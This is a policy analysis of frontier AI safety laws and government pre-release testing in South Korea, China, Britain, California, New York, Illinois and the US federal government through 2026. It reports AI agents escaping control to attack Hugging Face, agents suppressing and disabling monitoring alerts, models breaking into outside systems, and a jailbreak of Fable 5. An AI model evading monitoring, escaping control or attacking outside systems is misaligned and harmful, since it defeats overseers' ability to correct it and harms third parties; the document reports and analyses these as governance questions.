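China's 2024 document told companies to watch for models that might deceive people or copy themselves, and for the use of AI to write malware or make biological and chemical weapons, but it set no test questions or pass marks for these risks. In September 2025 the standards committee's *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* gave more attention to weapons and loss of human control, but it was guidance and created no duty to test or report. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, calls for stronger monitoring and assessment of AI risks. It gives regulators a firmer basis for requiring tests of severe risks but doesn't itself require any.

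### One model in both countries

Suppose a Chinese company trains a model that equals the best in the world, using 2 × 10^26 operations, and wants to offer it as a public chatbot in both countries. South Korea's AI Basic Act applies to foreign companies whose conduct affects the Korean market. If the company has no Korean office, it needs a local representative once it passes 1 trillion won in total revenue, 10 billion won in revenue from AI services or a million daily Korean users, according to Mondaq's *South Korea's New AI Basic Act*.

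| | South Korea | China |
|---|---|---|
| Why the rule applies | Compute, advanced technology and risk of serious harm | Release to the public |
| Before launch | Risk assessment, but no need to wait for approval | Self-assessment, then official review |
| Main concern of the tests | Threats to life, safety and basic rights | Prohibited content |
| Who receives the results | Science minister | Provincial CAC office, then national CAC |
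| If the company ignores the rule | An order to comply, then a fine of up to 30 million won; mostly suspended during the grace period | Officials can shut the service down |

In South Korea, the company could launch immediately. If the ministry accepted that the model met all three conditions, the company would have to assess dangers such as cyberattacks and report what it had done about them. In China, it would have to wait, possibly for months, while officials checked that at least 900 of 1,000 sampled answers were acceptable and that the model had refused at least 285 of 300 questions it should refuse. The company could pass these checks without testing whether its model could break into a computer network.

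If better algorithms let the company train an equally capable model with 9 × 10^25 operations, it would no longer have a safety duty in South Korea, but its duties in China would stay the same. If it kept the larger model and sold it only to manufacturers for use inside their factories, it wouldn't need to file in China, but the South Korean duty could still apply.

### Britain's unfinished promise

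Britain has promised a law but hasn't passed one. In February 2024 Peter Kyle, then the opposition Labour Party's technology spokesman, said a Labour government would require leading developers to share their safety test results, which they were then sharing only voluntarily. Labour promised "binding regulation" of the most powerful models in its election manifesto that June and won the election, but the government published no bill. In June 2025 the Guardian reported that ministers had delayed the law by at least a year to prepare a broader one that would also cover copyright. Australia may now pass a law before Britain does. 김 reports that in November 2026 the Australian government announced plans to require independent evaluations and incident reports from frontier developers. In September, OpenAI had told the Australian government that an AI agent had broken into a government website.

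## The laws of California, New York and Illinois

California, New York and Illinois passed their laws while Britain postponed its own. California's took effect on 1 January 2026, and the other two take effect a year later. All three grew out of a stricter California bill that never became law.

### SB 1047 and the veto

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Training with 10^26 operations cost roughly $125 million in chip time that year, so the two conditions applied to nearly the same models.

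The bill went well beyond reporting. Before starting to train, a developer would have needed a written safety plan and a way to shut the model down completely. The bill would have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack. Developers would also have had to report any safety incident to the state attorney general within 72 hours and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor every year.

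Eight of California's members of Congress intervened in the debate, an unusual step for a state bill, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, wrote that critics also worried the bill's thresholds would burden developers behind the frontier and still miss smaller models that became dangerous through more efficient training.

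Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He argued that a law aimed at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model. The trade group CCIA's *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025) summarised his objections as being that the bill was too broad and not properly based on risk. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) attributed the veto to objections from the tech industry.

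Newsom's point about smaller models looks stronger now, since Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with less than 10^26 operations. But he was arguing for covering more models, and the law he signed a year later covers fewer companies. It kept the 10^26 threshold and reserved its main duties for developers with more than $500 million in revenue.

That law, SB 53, followed an expert report commissioned by Newsom that strongly emphasized transparency. Wiener rewrote the bill around the report's findings in July 2025, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. SB 53 has no outside audit requirement, no shutdown requirement and no ban on releasing a dangerous model. Lobbying by technology companies weakened it further before it passed, according to Winshell (2025), *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*. Newsom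 signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 defines a frontier developer as a company that has trained, or started to train, a foundation model above the compute threshold. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also exceeded the revenue threshold in the previous calendar year, so a small laboratory owned by a large technology company counts as large.

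*California SB 53* (2025), as recorded in AGORA, places duties on all developers that train a model above the compute threshold, but only large developers can be fined. A start-up with little revenue could train such a model, fail to report an incident and pay no penalty under this law.

A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must explain how the company decides that a model has become dangerous, what the company does next, how it uses outside evaluators and how it protects unreleased weights. It must also cover risks from models that the company uses only internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight.

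The company must then follow its own framework. This requirement gives legal force to promises that companies used to make voluntarily. If a framework says outside biologists will test every model before release, releasing a model without that test would break the law, even though SB 53 doesn't require companies to hire biologists.

Companies still decide how much to promise. They can also change the framework at any time, as long as they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. A company could therefore drop a commitment and release a model weeks before explaining the change.

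Every frontier developer must publish a report with each new or substantially modified frontier model, covering basic facts such as the model's intended uses, its languages and any restrictions on its use. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. Developers can put all this in the system card, the technical document they already tend to publish with a model. They may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security, but they must explain the redactions in general terms and keep the full version for five years.

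A company must publish a report only when it makes a model available to others, so it need not publish one for a model it keeps internal. This matters more than it did in 2025. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that the models OpenAI is developing are "drastically more advanced" than those on the market.

California's SB 53 requires a large developer to send the Office of Emergency Services, the state agency that coordinates the response to earthquakes and wildfires, a summary every three months of any assessment of catastrophic risks from internal use of its models. The developer can set "another reasonable schedule" by telling the office in writing. Only officials with a specific need may see the summaries, and the public can't obtain them through a records request.

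Every frontier developer must also report a critical safety incident to the office within 15 days of discovering it. The law defines four kinds:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm. The law sets the bar for such a risk at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage.
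- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such behaviour don't count.

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Reporting is voluntary for incidents involving models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, however serious the incident.

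The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. For a company that barely qualifies as large, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. The EU can fine the same company up to €15 million.

SB 53 also bars companies from punishing employees who report dangers, but it protects only staff "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, blamed late amendments for this narrow definition. An engineer who notices a problem outside their own job may not be covered. California's general whistleblower law still protects any employee who reports a violation of SB 53, but it doesn't cover reports of dangers that break no law.

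### New York's rewrite

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, while SB 53 was still before California's lawmakers. The June text was closer to SB 1047. It would have barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

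Governor Kathy Hochul wanted a much milder law. She reportedly threatened to replace the bill's whole text with California's law or veto it, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Legislators at first refused, and Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) described a stalemate in which Hochul treated her proposal as a best offer.

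Hochul and the bill's sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, settled the dispute through a chapter amendment, a New York custom in which the governor signs a bill on the understanding that lawmakers will then pass a second one to change it. She signed the June text on 19 December 2025. Lawmakers introduced the replacement in January, and she signed it on 27 March 2026.

The replacement mostly follows California's wording. It drops the ban on dangerous releases, cuts the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million, and omits the audits and whistleblower protections that were in earlier drafts. It keeps a 72-hour deadline for incident notices. Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* attributes the changes to pressure from the technology industry and opposing pressure from sponsors who wanted stronger rules.

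Hochul's own explanation was that the bill "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). She had a point about the ban, since a company can't easily tell in advance which risks a court will find unreasonable. But cutting the fines by 90% didn't make the bill more specific.

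New York's final law may be stronger than California's in one respect. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that New York's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, has broad power to write rules under the law. California's Office of Emergency Services has no comparable power, so California would need a new law to change its 10^26 threshold. *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2026) calls the differences between the two laws minor but meaningful, and treats their convergence as more important.

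The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, more than 18 months after the legislature first passed it.

### Illinois adds an auditor

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. The act copies much of the California model, including a public framework, and adds a yearly independent audit of whether large developers are complying, which California and New York had dropped.

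The audit directly addresses the best-known criticism of SB 53. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objected that California holds companies to their own commitments but has no systematic way to verify that they keep them. Enforcement there depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. An auditor with access to a company's records can find broken commitments even if nobody has leaked them.

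Illinois lawmakers clarified who could act as an auditor and what the audit should include after hearing concerns from Anthropic, Senate Republicans, the state's emergency management agency and others, according to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. They also agreed to delay part of the law. Incident notices, whistleblower rules and a disclosure statement naming the company's contacts start on 1 January 2027, while the framework and audit duties start on 1 January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

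The delay is sensible because there isn't yet much of an auditing profession for frontier AI. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* estimates the delay gives the field about a year and a half to build expertise.

TechNet's complaint that such audits would be too subjective is only partly right. An auditor can establish objectively whether a company ran the tests it promised before a release, but has to judge whether its safeguards were adequate. Audits could also reward companies for promising less, because a company with a vague framework will pass more easily. The law's requirement that companies publish audit results should help a little.

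| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 29 September 2025 | 19 December 2025; amendments 27 March 2026 | 6 July 2026 |
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits 1 January 2028 |
| Main duties apply to | Developers above 10^26 operations and $500 million revenue | Same | Same |
| Incident notice | 15 days; 24 hours if life is at risk | 72 hours | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is at risk |
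| Who receives the notice | Office of Emergency Services; police or another authority if life is at risk | Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general; police or another authority if life is at risk |
| Outside audit | None | None | Every year |
| Whistleblower protection in the law | Staff who handle safety risks | None | Yes |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

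Carahsoft, a supplier of government technology, reports the Illinois deadlines, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) reports the fines.

### A theft of model weights

Suppose that on 1 March 2028 a large frontier developer discovers that an intruder has copied the weights of its newest model, which it trained with 3 × 10^26 operations. Nobody has been hurt.

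In California, a company whose model weights are stolen does not have to report the theft unless it results in death or injury, because the law counts it as a critical safety incident only in that case. New York and Illinois took their definitions largely from California, and MultiState found the three nearly identical, so the same is probably true there. In Europe, a company that has signed the Code of Practice has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

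On 20 April the thieves use the model to disable a hospital's network, and a patient dies. The developer doesn't know, because the model is running on the thieves' machines. On 10 May the police trace the attack to the stolen weights and tell the developer, which must then notify New York and Illinois by 13 May and California by 25 May. If more patients are in immediate danger, California and Illinois require a notice by 11 May.

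State officials could therefore go ten weeks without hearing from the company about the theft, when they could be warning hospitals or helping find the thieves. California's 24-hour rule wouldn't help, because it applies only to critical safety incidents, and a theft doesn't count as one until someone is hurt.

A company's framework must describe how it secures unreleased weights. If an intruder stole the weights because the company had ignored its own security measures, California might therefore be able to fine it even though nobody had been hurt. But the attorney general would first have to learn of the theft. In Illinois, an auditor might discover it during the yearly review.

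SB 1047 would have covered this case better. It counted the theft of weights as an incident if the theft demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, and it gave the company 72 hours to report it. SB 53 itself uses a wider definition in the part that sets out which employees it protects, where it also includes thefts that cause property damage.

### The first year of SB 53

Publishing a framework was the easy part of complying with SB 53. The legislature noted in the law that the major developers already had public frameworks, although not all of them reported consistently. Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for the law in December 2025, days before it took effect.

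Within six weeks, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own framework required for a model with such strong hacking abilities. OpenAI denied this, saying that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only to models that could also act independently for long periods. Such disputes are likely when each company writes its own rules, because the company is also best placed to explain what it meant by them.

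The attack on Hugging Face in July, which OpenAI's escaped agents sustained for about two and a half days, was a harder test. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes hundreds of agents acting together, and alleges that OpenAI found out only days later, when Hugging Face told it.

California officials concluded that the incident didn't meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Pho. Nobody was hurt, which rules out most of the law's definition of a reportable incident. Wiener told Pho that Newsom should have signed the earlier bill, SB 1047. He has a good case, because that bill's list of incidents included a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, if this raised the risk of critical harm.

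In August, OpenAI called on California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The law already required OpenAI to follow its framework when it used models internally, but it requires a public report only when the company releases a model.

On 4 September, Wiener, Bores and Daniel Didech, who sponsored the Illinois law, urged the leading laboratories to agree, separately from their state laws, on a common pace of development with independent checks. They said AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act (KTVU, *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact*, 2026).

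The public does not know what the Office of Emergency Services has received, because the law exempts incident reports and summaries of internal risk from public records requests. From 1 January 2027, the office must produce a yearly report on the incidents it has reviewed, with only totals and no company names. So few companies are above the threshold that officials may struggle to give specifics without revealing which company they mean. The attorney general must produce a similar report on whistleblowers.

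An episode that OpenAI reported in early October looks closer to SB 53's definition than the Hugging Face attack does. Agents that the company was using internally, not in a test designed to provoke deception, had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If the model was trained with more than 10^26 operations and the behaviour showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, OpenAI owed the state a report within 15 days. It isn't public whether the company sent one.

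### The lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents. His two claims rest on older California laws, one against unfair competition and one against public nuisances. No enforcement action under SB 53 was publicly known as of 6 December.

Bonta accuses OpenAI of ignoring its own internal policies and misleading the public about its safeguards. SB 53 forbids large developers to do either in connection with their frameworks, but the older laws he is suing under offer stronger remedies. SB 53 provides only for fines, whereas Bonta is asking the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. The fines he seeks are small, at $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026).

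According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Not all of these incidents were successful attacks on outsiders. The state learned the number through an investigation that began after a victim had gone public. SB 53 would have required reports on very few of the incidents, if any.

Bonta also alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reported his office's view that the known attacks "may just be the tip of the iceberg". If he is right about the subpoenas, even a direct legal demand can get limited answers, so a routine duty to report specified information looks more useful.

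OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out over a problem every major laboratory had identified. It said it had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. Its point about other laboratories is fair, since Anthropic's models also broke into outside systems. A few days earlier, four advocacy groups including Public Citizen had sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same unfair competition law. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) argues that none of the companies has a realistic plan to prevent further harm. No court has ruled on either case.

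### Whether transparency is enough

The best defence of the state laws is that officials know too little to write detailed rules. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, argues that governments may lock in rules that don't work if they act too early, and may leave the public exposed if they wait. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence. Companies design and disclose their own safety practices, and public bodies check what the companies claim.

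John Bailey reaches a similar view in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), written for the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank. He calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. There is also a political argument, as *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), from CSIS, another Washington think tank, found that the strictest state bills had failed while more modest ones that mirror industry practice had become law.

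The first year gives the transparency approach mixed support. Without a published framework, the Midas Project would have had no specific commitments to hold OpenAI to. But checks on compliance have barely begun. Even Newsom said SB 53 "does a little, not enough", and the Carnegie report recommends that California ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

Removing the injury condition would do the most to fix this. Requiring a short confidential notice when someone steals a model's weights, or when a model breaks out of its test environment, would place little burden on companies. Critics would likely object that the Office of Emergency Services would receive many reports about trivial events. OpenAI's figure of more than 80 cases suggests a manageable number, though other laboratories may have far more. The state could also ask for immediate notice only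 when outside systems were affected.

No state will require an outsider to check a developer's compliance until 2028. Wiener predicted in February that California might bring audits back under its next governor, and by then Illinois's experience may show whether they work.

New York and Illinois both followed California's law on frontier models closely, so there is little sign so far of the 50 different rulebooks that critics of state regulation worry about. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine thinks the three laws together are already a national standard in practice, since developers will offer their models in all three states. California's law also lets a company follow an equivalent federal incident rule instead, if the Office of Emergency Services approves it. But Congress and the White House may override the state laws before any such rule exists.

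California could change its threshold sooner. Its Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the definition of a frontier model. The department has to consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply, and whether outsiders can check. Compute meets both criteria better than measured ability does. The criteria would also allow the 10^25 threshold that Anthropic now recommends, which would cover some of the models that SB 53 currently misses.

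## The US government's return to testing models before release in 2026

For more than a year after President Trump revoked Biden's order, the federal government had no reporting rule for AI developers, only voluntary testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Its approach changed after April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it considered too powerful a cyberweapon to release to the public. Mythos can find serious software flaws and exploit them on its own, at scale. According to Mondaq, the administration changed its mind because of Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, which has similar abilities.

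Such a model is useful to both defenders and attackers, so it matters who gets it first. The companies that maintain hospital and bank software can repair many of the flaws it finds if they have it a month before everyone else. If everyone gets it on the same day, an attacker needs only one flaw that nobody has repaired yet. Much of what the administration did on AI in 2026 was meant to give defenders and the government a head start.

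As a modest first step, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's model-testing body, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. CAISI had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect Trump's priorities, and said it had completed more than 40 evaluations. The government had previously had no agreement with xAI, and so no agreed access to Grok-3.

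### How Executive Order 14409 works

Trump planned to sign a broader order on 21 May but called it off, saying he disliked "certain aspects". He had reportedly taken calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders (Mitchell, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, 2026). The May draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before other partners received it, while some in the industry wanted 14 days. The version he signed on 2 June allows 30 days (BGR, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order*, 2026).

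Section 3 of the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to set up the testing scheme with help from other departments.

They first had to create a classified benchmark that tests a model's "advanced cyber capabilities" and decide what level of ability makes a model a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides whether a model qualifies, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. Officials may share their assessments with developers "as appropriate".

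The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers that lets a company ask the government whether a model it is developing is covered. If it is, the company can give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and can work with the government to choose those partners. In the order, Trump also told CISA to help organisations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to covered models.

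Under the text, the 30 days come before the release to other partners, although news reports usually describe them as coming before public release. If a company plans to give a covered model to its partners on 1 October and to the public on 1 November, the government could have it from 1 September, two months before the public.

In the last clause of section 3, Trump wrote that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. But the clause doesn't stop an agency from restricting a model under another law, and section 5 expressly preserves the agencies' existing legal powers.

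Trump also had little choice about making the scheme voluntary. Just Security points out that a president needs a statute to impose licensing, and that this order doesn't invoke one. Biden had cited the Defense Production Act to require reports from developers.

### What changed from 2023

| | Biden's 2023 order | Trump's 2026 order |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Compulsory | Voluntary |
| Trigger | Published compute threshold of 10^26 operations, under the interim rule | Classified test of cyber ability |
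| Who applies the trigger | The company, from its own estimate | The director of the NSA |
| What the government receives | Training plans, security measures and the company's red-team results | Access to the model |
| When | While the company plans and trains the model | Up to 30 days before release to other partners |

A capability test suits the models of 2026 better than a compute threshold. Under Biden's interim rule, a company that trained the world's best hacking model with 6 × 10^25 operations would have had nothing to report, but the NSA could designate that model now. In 2023, a developer would have had to report a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations that was alarmingly good at biology but ordinary at hacking, which the 2026 benchmark would miss. CAISI could still test that model if its developer agreed.

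If the test is secret, a developer has to ask whether its model will be covered, and outsiders can't tell whether officials treat similar models alike. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* argues that either kind of trigger should serve only as a first screen, alongside tests for dangerous abilities and checks for important changes after training.

Like CAISI's earlier voluntary testing, the 2026 order does not cover training plans or computing clusters, so the government learns about a model later than it would have under BIS's proposed rule.

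### The export-control order against Anthropic

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received a letter on 12 June ordering it to cut off both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Mythos 5 was available only to selected organisations, while Fable 5 was a version with extra safeguards that anyone could use.

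Anthropic reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. The company couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so that evening it switched off both models for everyone.

The legal basis was export control law, which BIS administers. American rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the letter could apply to a foreign engineer in San Francisco. According to the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, officials feared that military intelligence in China, Russia and similar countries could use the models.

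This was an awkward use of export law. The Atlantic Council notes that export controls on AI usually target a defined use, such as developing a weapon, whereas BIS suspended a whole service for all foreigners. The only control on model weights then in the regulations, left over from Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, covered sending weights abroad, but customers who use Fable 5 over the internet never receive its weights. BIS had also stopped enforcing that control. Fear of Chinese military intelligence could justify blocking some users, but it is harder to see why it required cutting off a hospital in France.

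The government acted after Amazon researchers found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic said officials had given it only verbal evidence of the jailbreak, which essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company reviewed a demonstration and found that it turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. It said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same.

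Anthropic conceded that no developer can yet make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks. It aimed to make jailbreaks narrow or difficult to develop, and to detect those that still occurred through monitoring. It argued that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to justify recalling a model, every frontier developer would have to stop releasing models.

This argument is persuasive if Anthropic's description of the jailbreak is accurate. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders supported it in an open letter. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, said such information helps defenders far more than attackers, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law*. But Anthropic had a commercial interest, and the government never published its evidence, so outsiders can't fully judge the dispute.

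An unnamed White House official gave Politico a different account, in which the administration spent hours pleading with Anthropic to cooperate and turned to export controls only as "a last resort". The administration's requests aren't public. If this account is right, the government used its legal powers when it didn't get what it asked for, which makes the cooperation much less voluntary.

American officials and Britain's AI Security Institute had both helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch, as part of thousands of hours of red-teaming, but this didn't protect Anthropic. The company also had poor relations with the administration. In March the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label it usually reserves for foreign adversaries, and the two sides were still in court. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, it was hard to tell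 whether officials were worried about safety or wanted to hurt a company they disliked.

Commerce allowed some trusted partners to use the models again on 26 June and lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June. Anthropic restored it worldwide the next day, 19 days after the shutdown. Mythos 5 stayed limited to approved American organisations.

In return, Anthropic agreed to look actively for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity, according to the letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that lifted the controls. The administration had cancelled Biden's reporting duty as a burden, but it had now negotiated one with a single company. Because the talks were private, other developers don't know whether the government would expect the same of them.

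Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process set out in law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Congress has begun to consider emergency powers of this kind in bills such as the FRONTIER Act.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. Instead, it gave the model to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government, and said it did so at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news", according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reported that OpenAI also said it did not believe this kind of process "should become the long-term default".

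On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch, which followed on 9 July. The delay was only 13 days, and no legal order against OpenAI is publicly known. But OpenAI agreed to the delay two weeks after the government had shut down a competitor's models, while Fable 5 was still unavailable to most users. That very likely influenced OpenAI's decision.

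Industry had opposed Biden's reporting rule as a burden, though the rule would not have affected release dates. By the end of June, some in the industry wanted a return to Biden-style regulation, according to a Politico report summarised in PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026).

### A framework that nobody outside can read

The administration finished the voluntary framework around 1 August. On 4 August it went through the document with companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic (Forlini, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026). *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (Axios, 2026) reported that the White House did not plan to publish the framework and that companies that weren't invited "remain in the dark".

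Outsiders know about the framework mostly from people at the meetings. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reported that the framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either of the last two conditions. During the government's review, the model must stay in a high-security environment that keeps detailed logs of who uses it, and only some employees may have access. Officials from several parts of the government take part, and they asked companies to submit models as close to release as possible.

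Testing a nearly finished model is sensible because its abilities can change a lot during post-training. But testing this late leaves little time to fix serious problems. If officials find a dangerous ability in the third week of a 30-day review, the company has about a week to deal with it unless it delays the release.

The framework excludes open models. This spares their developers a burden, but it leaves a large gap in a policy meant to protect against cyberattacks, since nobody can take back weights that people have already downloaded. Joseph Hoefer, of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, said the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for advanced Chinese models such as Kimi K3 and Qwen, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). That is true of a scheme that depends on cooperation, but the framework also excludes American open models, whose developers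 could cooperate.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, requested the framework under the freedom-of-information law on 7 August. It sued on 1 September, according to its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). The two sides agreed on a narrower request that month, but on 30 October the government refused to release anything.

Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the list of withheld documents. The framework is a seven-page Word file dated 31 July. The only record the government listed on its legal authority is a 24 May draft of the executive order. The other 28 records, 46 pages in all, are mostly emails to AI companies naming the trusted partners "cleared for pre-release access" to a covered model. The earliest is dated 25 June, the day before OpenAI's limited release, and the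 latest is dated 17 September.

Officials said they had drawn the names from confidential customer lists that companies submitted for national security purposes. The White House was therefore receiving developers' customer lists and telling developers which customers could have the model early. This is more direct evidence of how the system works than anything officials have said in public.

### Whether this is licensing

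Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, has made the fullest case that the US government now has a licensing system for AI models. He argues that no single step created one, but that together the steps amount to one because the government now sets the standard, approves the early users and influences the release date. Conner (2026) points out in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for Lawfare, that outsiders still don't know which models the framework covers or whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The second question matters to Britain, which helped test Fable 5.

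Conner worries most about abuse. The administration could, for example, name the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and leave out its Democratic counterpart, and nobody outside would know. There is no evidence that it has done so. Secrecy is a bigger problem in choosing partners than in testing software because early access to a powerful model is valuable in itself.

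Critics on the right reached a similar conclusion. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who had testified against Biden's order in 2024, told Semafor that Trump's team seemed headed for something "far more arbitrary and burdensome". On 26 June, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that Trump's order had created an involuntary approval system, as the paper's author had predicted when Trump signed it.

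A Semafor columnist defended the secrecy. He thinks the framework is mainly meant to inform the government about upcoming models, which could help it with both cyberattacks and defence, and that the government would want to keep such knowledge private anyway. He also doubts there is much to hide, because nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe.

There are good reasons to keep the benchmark secret. Publishing the hacking tests would reveal to adversaries what the government can detect, and a developer could train its model to score below the threshold. These risks don't justify hiding the definition of a covered model, the steps of the review or the way a company can challenge a decision. If the framework contains as little as the columnist suspects, publishing it would do little harm. But the government told Protect Democracy that unauthorised disclosure could cause "grave damage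 to national security", although it had already shown the framework to a group of companies.

Secrecy also favours the companies that were shown the framework. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that the administration had largely left open-source developers out of the preview, and that a coalition from the left and right wanted the framework published. A start-up that builds a closed model with strong hacking abilities would have to volunteer for a review without having read its terms.

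"Licensing in practice" fairly describes June and July 2026, when one company lost its models overnight and another waited for approval. It may not fit the months since as well, because a company can still legally release a model without asking, and no later case of the government blocking a release is publicly known. An ordinary licensing system would at least give companies published criteria, deadlines and a right of appeal.

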